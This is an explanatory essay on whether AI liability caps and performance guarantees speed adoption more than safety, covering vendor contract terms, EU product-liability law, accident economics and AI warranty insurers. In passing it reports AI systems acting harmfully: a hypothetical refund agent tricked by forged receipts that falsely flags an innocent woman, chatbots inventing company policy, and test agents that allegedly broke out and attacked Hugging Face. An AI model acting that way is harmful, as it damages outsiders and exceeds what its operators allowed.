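# Do liability caps and performance guarantees spread AI faster than they make it safer?

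## Who pays when an AI system fails

A liability cap is a limit, set by a contract or statute, on what a firm must pay when its product does harm. A performance guarantee is a vendor's promise to pay, or to refund the price, when the product misses a stated level of performance. Oil companies have long worked under caps and jet-engine makers under guarantees, and firms that sell artificial intelligence now use both. Both can bring a new technology into wider use by reducing what sellers or buyers could lose from it.

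People disagree about the effects of liability caps and performance guarantees. Some expect businesses to use AI for risky work before it is ready, because somebody else will bear part of the loss. Others expect a vendor that pays for its own failures to build a more reliable product. Still others expect caps to bring useful tools to people who would otherwise wait years for them. The disagreement starts with who bears the loss when an AI system fails.

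### One failure, three parties

Suppose an online shop pays $60,000 a year for an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The agent reads refund requests and sends the money. One weekend a ring of fraudsters discovers that it accepts forged receipts, and by Monday it has paid out $400,000 that the shop did not owe. It has also matched some of the forged names to a woman who never bought anything there, and passed her details to a fraud register that banks share. Her bank freezes her account, and she loses $15,000 on a flat she was about to buy.

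The firm that built and sold the agent is the vendor. The shop that put it to work is the deployer. The woman is an outsider: someone the system harmed who has no contract with either of them. (The shop's own customers are not outsiders in this sense, since they accepted its terms when they bought.)

Suppose a court would hold the vendor at fault for the whole $415,000, and the woman sues the vendor and not the shop. Leaving out legal costs, this is where the loss comes to rest under different arrangements:

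| Arrangement | Vendor | Deployer | Outsider | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special terms | $415,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Contract cap at one year's fees | $75,000 | $340,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The same cap, and the deployer indemnifies the vendor | $60,000 | $355,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The same cap, and a separate guarantee that repays wrong refunds | $415,000 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| The same cap, and the deployer has insurance with a $25,000 deductible | $75,000 | $25,000 | $0 | $315,000 |
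| Statutory shield against outsiders' claims, no cap | $400,000 | $0 | $15,000 | $0 |
| Vendor goes bankrupt with $100,000 left, no cap | $100,000 | $303,600 | $11,400 | $0 |

The cap is an agreement between the vendor and the shop, so it reduces the shop's claim to $60,000 but doesn't affect the woman's. An indemnity is one party's promise to pay claims that others bring against another party. Either the vendor or the deployer can give one. If the shop, as deployer, indemnifies the vendor, the shop ultimately pays the $15,000 that the woman claims from the vendor.

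The value of a guarantee depends on what it pays and whether the liability cap applies to it. A promise to refund the fee is worth at most $60,000 to the shop. A promise to reimburse the shop for the wrong refunds is worth $400,000 if the contract exempts it from the cap, and at most $60,000 if it doesn't.

Insurance moves the loss to an insurer, but the shop still pays some of that $315,000 over the years through its premiums. The policy may also exclude some kinds of loss, and some insurers now exclude losses from AI.

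The arrangements in the last two rows affect people who never agreed to them. A liability shield is a law that frees a firm from paying for certain harms if it meets stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan. Several bills in the United States would give AI developers one. Bankruptcy has a similar effect without any legislator deciding on it. The owners of a limited company lose no more than they invested, so if the company can't pay its debts, its creditors share its remaining assets, here about 24 cents for each dollar owed. A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. A start-up selling agents that can move other people's money may well be judgment-proof from its first day, whatever its contracts contain.

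### What AI vendors now promise

When an AI system fails, the loss tends to fall on whoever put it to work. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), from a news outlet that covers payments, reports that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay when their chatbots invent company policy. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes an AI trading bot that sent $250,000 instead of a small tip, and says users are responsible. *Agents IA* (2026), from the French trade site ActuIA, reports that JPMorgan Chase warned on 13 October 2026 that customers who give an AI agent their login details will bear the resulting losses.

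Contracts push the same way. The best-known figures come from Olga Mack, an affiliate of CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology, who drew on data from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts. Mack, in *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, compared a sample of AI contracts with ordinary contracts for online software (software as a service, or SaaS):

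| Share of contracts in which | AI vendors | Online software |
|---|---|---|
| the vendor caps its own liability | 88% | 81% |
| the contract caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| the vendor warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| the vendor commits to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack reads the top two rows as an imbalance that shifts burdens to customers. That is fair, but AI differs little from other software there. Software vendors capped their liability long before AI, and a seven-point gap is weak evidence when Mack doesn't say how many AI contracts are in the sample. The warranty row is more striking because AI vendors are less than half as likely as other software vendors to promise even that the product does what its manual describes. Mack reports that they defend this by arguing that probabilistic output makes a rigid warranty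 hard to enforce.

The large companies' own terms bear most of this out. Their caps follow nearly the same formula:

- OpenAI's Services Agreement, in the version of 1 May 2025, limits each side's total liability to "the total amount Customer paid to OpenAI during the twelve months" before the event.
- Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set the limit at "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months".
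- Microsoft's Online Subscription Agreement, dated March 2019, allows direct damages up to "the amount paid under this agreement for the Online Service" over the 12 months before the claim arose, and $5,000 for free products. Its newer Customer Agreement uses the same twelve-month measure for subscriptions, according to the clause database Law Insider.
- Google Cloud also counts the fees of the previous twelve months, with $5,000 for free services.

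This formula bases the vendor's maximum liability only on the price of the service. A developer who spends $300 a month on a model can recover at most $3,600, whether the agent sorts holiday photographs or has access to a bank account. When a vendor halves its prices, it also halves its maximum liability, even though the task is no safer.

The formula also covers less than it seems to. OpenAI and Anthropic both exclude indirect losses, including lost profits, before applying the cap, and lawyers could dispute whether $400,000 in mistaken refunds is a direct loss. Both caps are mutual on paper, but neither company applies its cap to indemnities, which cover claims by outsiders. OpenAI's customer must pay for any third party's claim related to "Customer Applications", meaning the products a customer builds on OpenAI's models. If the shop had built its refund agent that way, it would owe OpenAI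 whatever the woman won from OpenAI, without limit. Anthropic's customers owe it a narrower indemnity, for claims related to the data they supply or to uses that break its rules. A claim over an agent that misread the shop's own records might still fall into the first category.

None of these documents includes a guaranteed rate of correct answers or finished tasks. OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation, which puts it in Mack's 17%, but not that they will meet the customer's requirements. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and disclaims any warranty that outputs are accurate. Microsoft warrants that its online services will meet a separate service-level agreement, and limits the customer to the remedies in that agreement. OpenAI accepts no liability at all for beta versions, so customers who use new capabilities before general release have the least protection.

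Both AI companies' terms make customers responsible for checking the output. Anthropic's customers must evaluate whether outputs suit their use, "including where human review is appropriate". That is reasonable for a chatbot that drafts letters, but awkward for an agent that a shop buys so that nobody has to look at each refund.

Vendors do cover one risk without a cap, which is a claim that AI output infringes somebody's intellectual property. By the end of 2023 Anthropic had joined Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others in offering paying customers this protection, according to the legal news service JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. OpenAI's *Service Terms* cover output that enterprise customers use or distribute, and Google publishes a list of the AI services that qualify, including Gemini. Only a third of the AI vendors in Mack's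 sample indemnify customers for such claims, so the big companies offer more protection here than most vendors. They probably do so because corporate buyers were worried about copyright and only the vendor knew what had gone into the training data. Nobody has made a comparable standard offer to cover payments that an AI agent sends to the wrong people.

### What a contract cannot do to an outsider

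A contract binds only the parties to it, so the woman with the frozen account can sue the vendor for her full $15,000 whatever the vendor and the shop agreed. Her claim could still fail for other reasons, such as an inability to prove fault.

AI systems can harm outsiders without being sold. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is suing OpenAI after 700 of its AI agents allegedly attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) reports. These were test agents, so there was no purchase and no twelve months of fees on which to base a liability cap. A bipartisan group of US senators wants to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models that others misuse, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

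The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), requires member states to ensure that neither contracts nor national law limit a producer's liability to people injured by its defective products. The definition of "product" now includes software. The directive's explanatory recitals add that this covers cloud software and that the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. A firm that puts its own name on a system someone else built also counts as one. The rules apply to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026.

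Under the Directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was at fault. Where technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court must presume the defect or the causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely, and the producer may then try to rebut the presumption. A producer is not liable if the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, so a firm whose model fails in a way nobody foresaw may try to use this defence. Yet the recitals state that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. Courts will have to decide how to reconcile the two, and the answer may differ by country. Finland will keep its long-standing refusal to allow the defence, according to the law firm Reed Smith's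 *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

However, the woman in the example gets nothing from the Directive. It compensates natural persons for death, injury, damage to property not used purely for work, and the loss of private data. It does not cover pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any of these harms. If the vendor's software had been steering a delivery robot that broke her wrist, no liability cap could have limited her claim. Because it froze her bank account instead, she must rely on ordinary national law, which will usually require her to prove fault. The Directive also gives companies such as the shop no claim for their own losses, and firms remain free to divide the final bill among themselves.

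The European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have covered claims based on fault. Jahangir (2026) discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers have since split over whether to bring such rules back.

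Bankruptcy defeats a claim under the Directive as easily as one under a contract. Member states may set up a compensation scheme for cases where the liable firms are insolvent, but they are not obliged to. A directive also generally gives one private party no claim against another until a country has put it into national law. With fewer than four months left to do so, Reed Smith counted three of the 27 countries that had finished, twelve with drafts, and five with no visible progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), by a consultant in Austria who is about to release his own app, reports that the Austrian government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December.

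In their recitals, the European Union's lawmakers predicted that clearer liability for new technologies would "encourage the roll-out and uptake" of AI, presumably because people are more willing to use products when they can be compensated for harm. They therefore did not see themselves as trading adoption for safety. They gave no evidence for the prediction. Still, a firm's freedom from liability is only one of the things that can speed up adoption.

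### Care, activity and total harm

Who pays matters partly because it changes what people do, and economists who study accidents separate two kinds of change. The care level is how much a party does to prevent harm each time it acts. The vendor might test the agent on forged receipts, and the shop might send any refund over $200 to a human. The activity level is how often, and for what, a party uses the technology. For the shop, this includes how many refunds the agent handles and whether the shop also lets it pay suppliers and staff.

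Moral hazard occurs when someone takes less care because another party bears part of the loss. Here it can be two-sided, since the vendor and the shop could each have stopped the fraud. A cap weakens the vendor's reason to test, and a full guarantee weakens the shop's reason to check. No simple transfer of the loss therefore gives both the right incentive.

The law controls how carefully a business uses AI more easily than how much AI it uses. Under a fault rule, a judge can ask whether the shop should have set a refund limit, but will seldom ask whether it should have given the agent so many refunds to handle. A shop that takes every reasonable precaution can therefore use the agent more without paying for the extra accidents. No-fault liability, as in the European Directive, makes the producer pay for them, at least for the harms it covers.

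Both levels enter a simple yardstick for whether a cap or a guarantee has made things better or worse:

**total harm = uses × failure rate × loss per failure**

More care lowers the failure rate or the loss per failure. More activity means more uses, and it often raises the loss per failure too, because people give AI systems bigger jobs as they grow confident in them.

Suppose the agent handles a million refunds a year, gets 1% of them wrong, and loses $40 on each mistake. Total harm is $400,000. The vendor then offers better terms, use doubles to two million refunds, and the average stake rises by a quarter, to $50. If the agent is no more reliable than before, total harm is $1 million. Uses and stakes together have grown by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5, so the failure rate must fall by 60%, from 1% to 0.4%, to keep total harm at $400,000. A vendor that halved its failure rate could advertise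 the improvement, but total harm would still rise by 25%.

An AI product can therefore become safer and still do more damage in the same year if more people use it. Judging whether a cap or a guarantee did good requires evidence on both failure rates and adoption.

The measure should also subtract the losses from whatever the AI replaces, since that usually failed sometimes too. Suppose human clerks would otherwise have handled those two million refunds and made mistakes in 1.5% of them, at $50 each. They would have lost $1.5 million, so even the unimproved agent, which loses $1 million, is safer. But if the clerks got only 0.5% wrong, they would have lost $500,000, and switching to the agent doubled the harm. When the AI does a task that nobody did before the AI made it cheap, there is nothing to subtract, and every failure adds to the harm. How much of the growth in use replaces worse methods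 and how much is new will often matter more than the failure rate.

An average also leaves out how concentrated the losses are. An agent that loses $400,000 in one weekend has the same average loss over a year as one that loses about $7,700 every week. A shop can budget for the weekly loss, but the weekend loss could bankrupt a small shop. If the same trick works on every shop that uses the vendor's agent, it could bankrupt the vendor too, and the guarantee would then be worth only what the shops could recover in bankruptcy court.

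## The case that a capped loss brings risky use forward

A vendor that could lose everything if its product fails has a strong reason to wait until the product is reliable. A cap weakens that reason because the vendor earns just as much from an early release, while someone else bears part of the loss. Opponents of caps on AI liability mostly reason this way, and the theory behind their argument is forty years old.

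Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) examines people and firms that can't pay for all the harm they might cause. Shavell pointed out that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that costs others $100,000 like one that costs them $30,000, since either would take everything that person has. He also gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that plans to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100 million, so it may build a plant that isn't worth the danger and then spend too little on running it safely.

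### The sums behind a skipped precaution

The argument comes down to two expressions, which Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, sets side by side. Let x be the cost of care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, h the harm, and y the firm's assets. The best level of care for everybody together minimises

**x + p(x) × h**

but the firm minimises

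**x + p(x) × min(y, h)**

where min(y, h) is whichever of the two is smaller. If the firm's assets fall short of the harm, it undervalues every reduction in risk, and the poorer it is, the less care it takes. A liability cap has the same effect on a rich firm, because the cap takes the place of y.

Suppose a faulty AI system could do $100 million of harm, and $1 million of extra testing would cut the probability from 2% to 0.5%. The firm compares that $1 million with the fall in what it expects to pay:

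| Most the firm can lose | Expected payment without the testing | Expected payment with it | Saving | Does it test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million (no cap) | $2 million | $0.5 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
| $67 million | $1.33 million | $0.33 million | $1 million | Indifferent |
| $20 million | $0.4 million | $0.1 million | $0.3 million | No |

The break-even cap is the cost of the precaution divided by the fall in probability, or $1 million ÷ 1.5% ≈ $67 million. Any cap above that would not discourage the precaution in this example. A $20 million cap would, but a $100,000 test that achieved the same improvement would still pay for itself. Caps should therefore do the most harm to expensive safety work whose benefits only modestly exceed its cost.

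The capped firm also expects to pay only $0.4 million if it releases the untested system, while the expected harm is $2 million. It will therefore go ahead with any release that earns more than $0.4 million, although a release worth less than $1.5 million shouldn't happen even with the testing.

The same arithmetic determines when the firm releases a system. Suppose the system improves, so its yearly probability of causing the $100 million accident halves each year, from 4% now to 2%, 1% and then 0.5%. Releasing it would earn $600,000 a year. With full liability, the firm waits three years, until the expected loss has fallen to $500,000 a year. With a $20 million cap, it releases after one year, when its expected liability is $400,000 a year. The firm earns $1.2 million in the two extra years on the market, and the expected harm is $3 million. Under these assumptions, each halving of the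 cap brings release forward by about a year.

That comparison includes only what the firm earns. If customers gain far more from the product than they pay for it, the early release may be worth the harm. Defenders of caps rely heavily on that possibility.

Shavell noted that the effect of a cap on care depends on the legal rule. Under strict (no-fault) liability, taking care only makes a payment less likely, while under a fault rule a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would accept the $1 million of testing as proper care, testing would save the firm its entire expected payment, 2% of its maximum loss, and the break-even cap would drop from $67 million to $50 million. A firm with a $60 million cap would then test under a fault rule but not under strict liability. However, the fault rule has little effect on release dates because it doesn't change activity levels.

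Voluntary insurance doesn't close the gap either. A firm with $20 million in assets that bought $100 million of cover would spend four-fifths of its premium on losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Shavell concluded that such firms will often buy too little insurance, or none.

### When bankruptcy makes precautions cheap

The theory has an exception. Beard (1990) showed in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* that when precautions cost money, a firm that might go bankrupt may take either too much care or too little. Victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on safety, so in effect they pay for part of the precautions.

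Suppose a firm has $20 million and a 60% chance of causing $25 million of harm, which would bankrupt it. A $3 million precaution would cut that chance to 50%. Without the precaution, the owners have a 40% chance of keeping $20 million, or $8 million on average. With it, they have a 50% chance of keeping $17 million, or $8.5 million on average, so they buy it, even though it costs $3 million and prevents only $2.5 million of expected harm.

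Shavell granted the point in 2005 but answered that it matters less the rarer the accident. The earlier testing example supports him. If a firm with $20 million in assets bought the $1 million of testing, its victims would bear, on average, only 0.5% of that cost, a subsidy of $5,000. Beard's effect could matter for a business that fails its customers every other month, but hardly for one whose main worry is a single disaster. The effect also depends on bankruptcy. A solvent firm whose contract caps its liability at $20 million owes the same amount after an accident however much it spent on safety, so it gets no subsidy.

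### Which developers could pay $20 billion

How far the judgment-proof argument applies to AI depends on how much developers could pay. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), Cristian Trout asked which developers could survive an unexpected $20 billion judgment. He chose that figure because it is roughly the most insurance any one company can buy. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that insures AI products, although it didn't fund the paper.

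On his mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon passed easily. Each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and their finances can't have changed enough in a year for a $20 billion judgment to threaten any of them. Small developers failed. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, had annualised revenue of about $100 million, so the judgment equalled 200 years of sales. It would still fail if its sales had grown tenfold since.

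OpenAI was the hard case, and its finances have changed a great deal. The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, supplies the later figures here:

| OpenAI | 2024 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion in the year | $10 billion in the quarter |
| Loss | about $5 billion in the year | $10.9 billion in the quarter (adjusted operating loss) |
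| $20 billion as a multiple of revenue | more than five years' worth | six months' worth |

The judgment is no longer an impossible sum, but it is still a very large one. OpenAI has no profits to pay it from, so its survival would depend on its investors. They already cover losses of more than $20 billion every six months, which suggests they could find the money. But they cover those losses because they expect growth, and a judgment of this size would probably follow a disaster that put the growth in doubt. Trout worried in 2025 that frightened investors might rush to sell, and higher revenues don't remove that danger.

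He thought Anthropic was the most likely of the other start-ups to raise the money, and he considered Elon Musk's xAI safer than its revenue implied because Musk was worth about $374 billion. His view of xAI is generous, since shareholders don't have to pay a company's debts.

Trout was surprised to conclude, contrary to his earlier work, that judgment-proofness is not the main thing weakening care among the major developers. He is probably right for a $20 billion loss, but that figure is the limit of insurance, not of what a disaster could cost. Suppose the testing example is multiplied by a thousand, and a developer, which could be OpenAI, can pay only $20 billion towards $100 billion of harm. That developer skips a $1 billion precaution that would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm.

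The basic model leaves out one reason for large start-ups to be careful, which is that owners of a bankrupt company lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, and owners with that much at stake have good reason to avoid bankruptcy. A cap that the company can easily afford also removes this reason for care, because the company then survives the accident.

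### Pressures that a cap adds to

Trout suspects that other forces matter more than limited assets. He guesses that Musk and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wouldn't run their companies much differently if each had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash to cover accidents. That is only a hunch, but his list of other forces is persuasive.

The first reason developers may neglect rare disasters is competition. Customers notice false answers, so the race for market share encourages developers to reduce them. Work on preventing rare disasters doesn't attract customers in the short term. A start-up that is losing money also has more to fear from falling behind its rivals than from a lawsuit that may never come. As evidence of neglect, Trout cites press reports of developers that rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning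 researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. The reports describe haste at particular companies and the survey records what researchers want, so neither measures how far developers' care falls short.

Safety research is also easy to copy. Suppose $5 million of research would cut the probability of a $100 million accident by 1.5 percentage points at each of five firms. Expected losses would fall by $1.5 million per firm and $7.5 million in total, so the research is worth doing, but no firm will pay for it alone, even without a liability cap.

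Expecting a bailout has much the same effect as a liability cap. Managers who think the government would absorb half of a $100 million loss plan for a $50 million loss, and the $1 million of testing is no longer worth the money. Trout is less sure of this argument. He looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the government gave the companies responsible little help, and he expects that public anger after an AI disaster would make a rescue less likely.

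Venture capital rewards founders who take big risks, and Trout argues that the firm willing to build the most powerful system fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. A founder who thinks the risk is half its true size expects the testing to save only $0.75 million and skips it, even with unlimited liability.

These pressures make caps more dangerous and their removal less effective. A founder who underrates the risk by a fifth would still test under full liability, but the cap below which he stops testing rises from $67 million to $83 million. A founder who underrates it by half won't test even without a cap. Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophes, which he expects to reduce harm only under particular conditions. He cites strong evidence from environmental damage, including a study of oil drilling in Texas, that firms with limited assets take less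 care.

### What customers and reputation can do

Customers can undo the effect of a cap if they understand the risk. Suppose the $100 million of harm would fall on the vendor's own customers. Under a $20 million cap they bear the other $80 million, and the testing cuts their expected loss by $1.2 million. They should be willing to pay up to that much more for the tested product. With the vendor's own saving of $0.3 million, the testing is worth $1.5 million to the vendor, the same as without a cap. If customers notice only half the improvement, the total falls to $0.9 million and the vendor doesn't test.

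Shavell made the general point in 2005 that buyers who may suffer the harm take it into account when they buy, based on what they know about the product. Buyers' knowledge of AI is patchy. Trout finds that everyday reliability is fairly easy to see, because reviewers and public benchmarks track it, but that businesses struggle to judge what a complex, fast-changing system will do throughout their operations. For example, a shop can find out how often a refund agent makes mistakes on ordinary receipts, but will have much more trouble finding out how the agent responds to a new kind of forgery.

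Unlike customers, outsiders can't influence safety by paying extra for a safer product. The argument against caps is strongest for outsiders facing a bankrupt or shielded firm, yet contract caps affect only customers, who have at least some power to demand safety.

Reputation protects outsiders to some extent, because no firm wants to be known for a disaster. But the public may blame a whole industry for one firm's accident, so a careless firm can benefit from the reputation of careful ones. Trout gives the example of nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American plant operators set up a joint body to inspect one another, and its findings now affect their insurance premiums. Trout considers this an unusually successful case of self-regulation, but it took an accident to start it. Reputation also gave the industry a reason to hide things. When the plant's owner sued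 the manufacturer and embarrassing evidence began to come out, other operators pressed the two companies to settle.

### Bills that would override the contracts

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, wants legislation rather than contracts to decide who is liable. In July 2026 its report *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* argued that leading developers use their contracts to push liability onto smaller firms and start-ups, which can do little to test or repair the underlying model. The institute has two draft laws for American states that would stop this: the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which imposes strict liability, and the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*.

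| | Strict-liability bill | Product-liability bill |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths, 500 substantial injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Harm from a defective model, with no minimum |
| What the victim must prove | That the model caused the harm | That the model was defective and caused the harm |
| Who pays | Developers of the most powerful models | Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct helped to cause the harm |
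| Contract terms | No waivers or caps on claims under the bill, and no indemnities for developers | The same |

Under either bill, a developer could not argue in its defense that the model acted on its own. The strict-liability bill covers companies that control such a model and have done a training run of more than 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold that each state could change. Under that bill, a developer that publishes its model for download would also be liable for foreseeable catastrophes over the next five years.

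The criticism of contracts fits OpenAI, which requires a broad indemnity from its customers, better than it fits Anthropic, and the drafts include no figures on how common such clauses are. An indemnity also covers only what the firm giving it can pay. If a start-up with $2 million builds on a developer's model and an outsider wins $50 million from the developer, the developer can recover at most $2 million and must bear the other $48 million, so it still has a strong reason to be careful. The clause weakens that incentive most when the customer is big enough to pay, so a tiny start-up is not the best example of the problem, even if the clause treats it badly.

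Neither bill would much help the shop whose refund agent paid out $400,000 to fraudsters. The loss is far too small for the strict-liability bill to cover, and American product-liability law generally leaves a business's purely financial losses to its contracts.

A larger gap is that neither bill requires developers to hold insurance or a minimum level of assets, two of the remedies that Shavell considered in 1986. The strict-liability bill does use another of them. It extends liability to whoever controls the developer day to day and lets victims claim the full amount from any developer that contributed to the model, but it exempts passive investors. A small developer without a wealthy parent company would therefore face unlimited legal liability but could still lose no more than it owns.

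For such a firm, strict liability could even make matters worse. Shavell found that limited assets weaken care more under strict liability than under a fault rule, because a careful firm still has to pay under strict liability. The bill keeps ordinary negligence claims, but that doesn't restore the incentive, for the same reason. The Future of Life Institute answers that victims can't prove carelessness when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory, and that a fault rule courts can't apply gives nobody a reason to be careful. Its product-liability bill would address that difficulty more directly by requiring developers to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years. If any were missing, a court could assume that they would have counted against the developer.

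## The case that guarantees make vendors build more reliable systems

A liability cap reduces the share of a loss that the vendor bears, and a guarantee increases it. If caps make vendors less careful, guarantees should make them more careful. Economists developed three versions of this idea around 1980, for cars and refrigerators. A warranty can signal which product is better, give the seller an incentive to improve a worse one, or divide the work of preventing failures between seller and buyer. Firms that sell guarantees for AI now rely on all three.

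### A promise only the better vendor can afford

Suppose two vendors each charge $1 per invoice for an agent that processes invoices. Vendor A's agent fails on 1% of them and vendor B's on 5%, but A spends more on running its agent, and buyers can't tell the two apart. Each vendor considers promising $20 for every failure:

| Per invoice | Vendor A (1% fail) | Vendor B (5% fail) |
|---|---|---|
| Running cost | $0.75 | $0.60 |
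| Profit with no guarantee | $0.25 | $0.40 |
| Expected cost of the $20 promise | $0.20 | $1.00 |
| Profit with the promise | $0.05 | –$0.60 |
| Largest payment it can afford to promise | $25 | $8 |

Without a guarantee, the worse vendor, B, earns more than A and can undercut it. With a $20 guarantee, only A makes money, so buyers can tell from the guarantee which agent is more reliable. Any payment between $8 and $25 has this effect. Refunding the $1 price does not, because it costs A only one cent per invoice and B five, which both can easily afford.

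Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, credits the economist Michael Spence with a 1977 model of warranties. In it, many sellers compete, the better ones offer larger warranties, and buyers know from experience how warranties relate to quality.

To cover the guarantee, B would have to charge at least $1.60, while A can sell for 95 cents. According to Wehrt's *Warranties* (1998), the more reliable firm wins the market if its running cost plus expected payments is lower than its rival's. In this example, A meets that condition whenever a failure costs the buyer more than $3.75. A buyer who loses only $2 per failure is better off with B. A full guarantee therefore favours the agent with the lowest total cost, which may not be the most reliable one.

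Grossman considered a market with only one seller, as is common with new products, and a buyer who knows nothing of the seller's record. Suppose a processed invoice is worth $3 to the buyer and a failure leaves the buyer $20 worse off than a success. With a $20 guarantee, the buyer will pay up to $3 without knowing the failure rate. If the seller instead offers a $2.80 price and a $10 guarantee, it gives up 20 cents and saves $10 times its failure rate, so it gains only if it fails more than 2% of the time. In that case, the buyer's extra expected loss is more than the 20-cent discount. A buyer who works this out refuses the offer, so the seller does best to offer the full guarantee from the start.

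By that reasoning, a buyer offered a language model "as is" should assume the worst about it. Businesses regularly buy on those terms, so some of Grossman's assumptions don't fit AI. He assumed that both sides can easily observe a failure, such as a car breaking down or a lawyer losing a case. Both sides can easily see that a refund went to the wrong person, but not that a legal memo is mediocre. He also assumed that the buyer can't affect the failure rate, but the shop with the refund agent can. Grossman was surprised that sellers didn't offer warranties more often.

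### Paying for failures and dividing the work

Signalling sorts vendors by how good they already are. Grossman took each seller's quality as fixed, so his argument can't show that guarantees improve it. The incentive argument does, by the same reasoning as for caps. The more a vendor must pay for each failure, the more it is worth spending to prevent one. As Wehrt explains, a full guarantee equals the buyer's loss, so the vendor weighs the cost of each improvement against the whole loss it prevents. Suppose vendor B could match A's reliability for an extra 15 cents per invoice. With a $20 guarantee, B would make the improvement because it would save 80 cents per invoice in payouts. With a $2 guarantee, it would save only 8 cents, so B wouldn't make the improvement.

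Full guarantees are nevertheless rare. George Priest, a law professor, proposed an explanation in 1981. *A theory of the consumer product warranty* (1982), a shortened version, treats a warranty as a contract that assigns the tasks of keeping a product useful and insuring against its failure, each to whichever side can do it more cheaply. Refrigerator warranties, for example, exclude dislodged shelves because the owner can put one back for less than it costs to send a repairman. Under this theory, the refund agent's vendor would cover losses from misread receipts, and the shop would cover losses from its own decision to let the agent send $10,000 without anyone checking.

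Priest expected sellers' guarantees to exclude losses that neither the seller nor the customer can prevent when those losses vary a lot between customers. Otherwise, customers with little at stake would pay for the losses of customers with much more at stake. This is a reasonable defence of AI vendors' caps, because a customer who uses a model to sort holiday photographs has no reason to insure one who uses the same model to move money.

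Priest tested his theory on 62 consumer warranties from 1974. He found that manufacturers with more market power didn't offer less cover, which counted against the idea that warranties simply exploit buyers. He also found more variety than the signal theory predicts. Whitford (1982), in *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty*, accepted that Priest's considerations matter but denied that they explain everything. Two-thirds of the warranties made the buyer pay to send a faulty product to a service centre. Priest suggested that customers who lived nearby might prefer this to a higher price that included transport. Whitford pointed out that the clause might equally discourage people from claiming, and that few buyers would notice it when they bought.

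Whitford's objection is the more convincing argument in the case of AI. If the terms only reflected who could prevent a failure most cheaply, a vendor would cover mistakes caused by its model's training, which customers can neither inspect nor repair. Anthropic disclaims any warranty of accuracy without distinguishing these mistakes from others. Uneven stakes can justify excluding large knock-on losses, but they don't explain why a vendor would refuse to cover even the invoice it got wrong.

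### Who sells guarantees for AI

Several young companies offer to fill that gap. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* describes a warranty for vendors that pays if an AI product misses a threshold defined in the contract. The insurers Chaucer Group and Greenlight Re back it. Armilla markets the warranty with Spence's argument, calling it a credible signal that a product meets the standards its vendor claims. It gives four anonymous examples. In one, a customer hesitated over a tool for reviewing contracts, and the warranty's accuracy benchmarks supposedly sped up the sale. None of the examples includes a failure rate.

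Michael Giuliano of the risk firm McGill and Partners told Weldon (2025), in *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?*, that the warranty pays once a chatbot goes outside its defined limits and causes a loss, while under a typical liability policy the customer would have to sue the technology provider to get the money. Steve Morris, who runs a marketing agency, said such cover tends to "unfreeze legal and compliance teams" that have held up AI projects. It could speed up adoption in this way even if the chatbots never improved.

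The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, makes the incentive argument more directly. *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025) describes its three products: a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1, audits that try to make an agent fail, and insurance priced according to how safe the agent proves to be. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, compares this to cheaper car insurance for drivers with airbags. He said insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and predicted a market of $500 billion by 2030. *AIUC $40m* (Neely, 2026) reports that the company has since raised $40 million.

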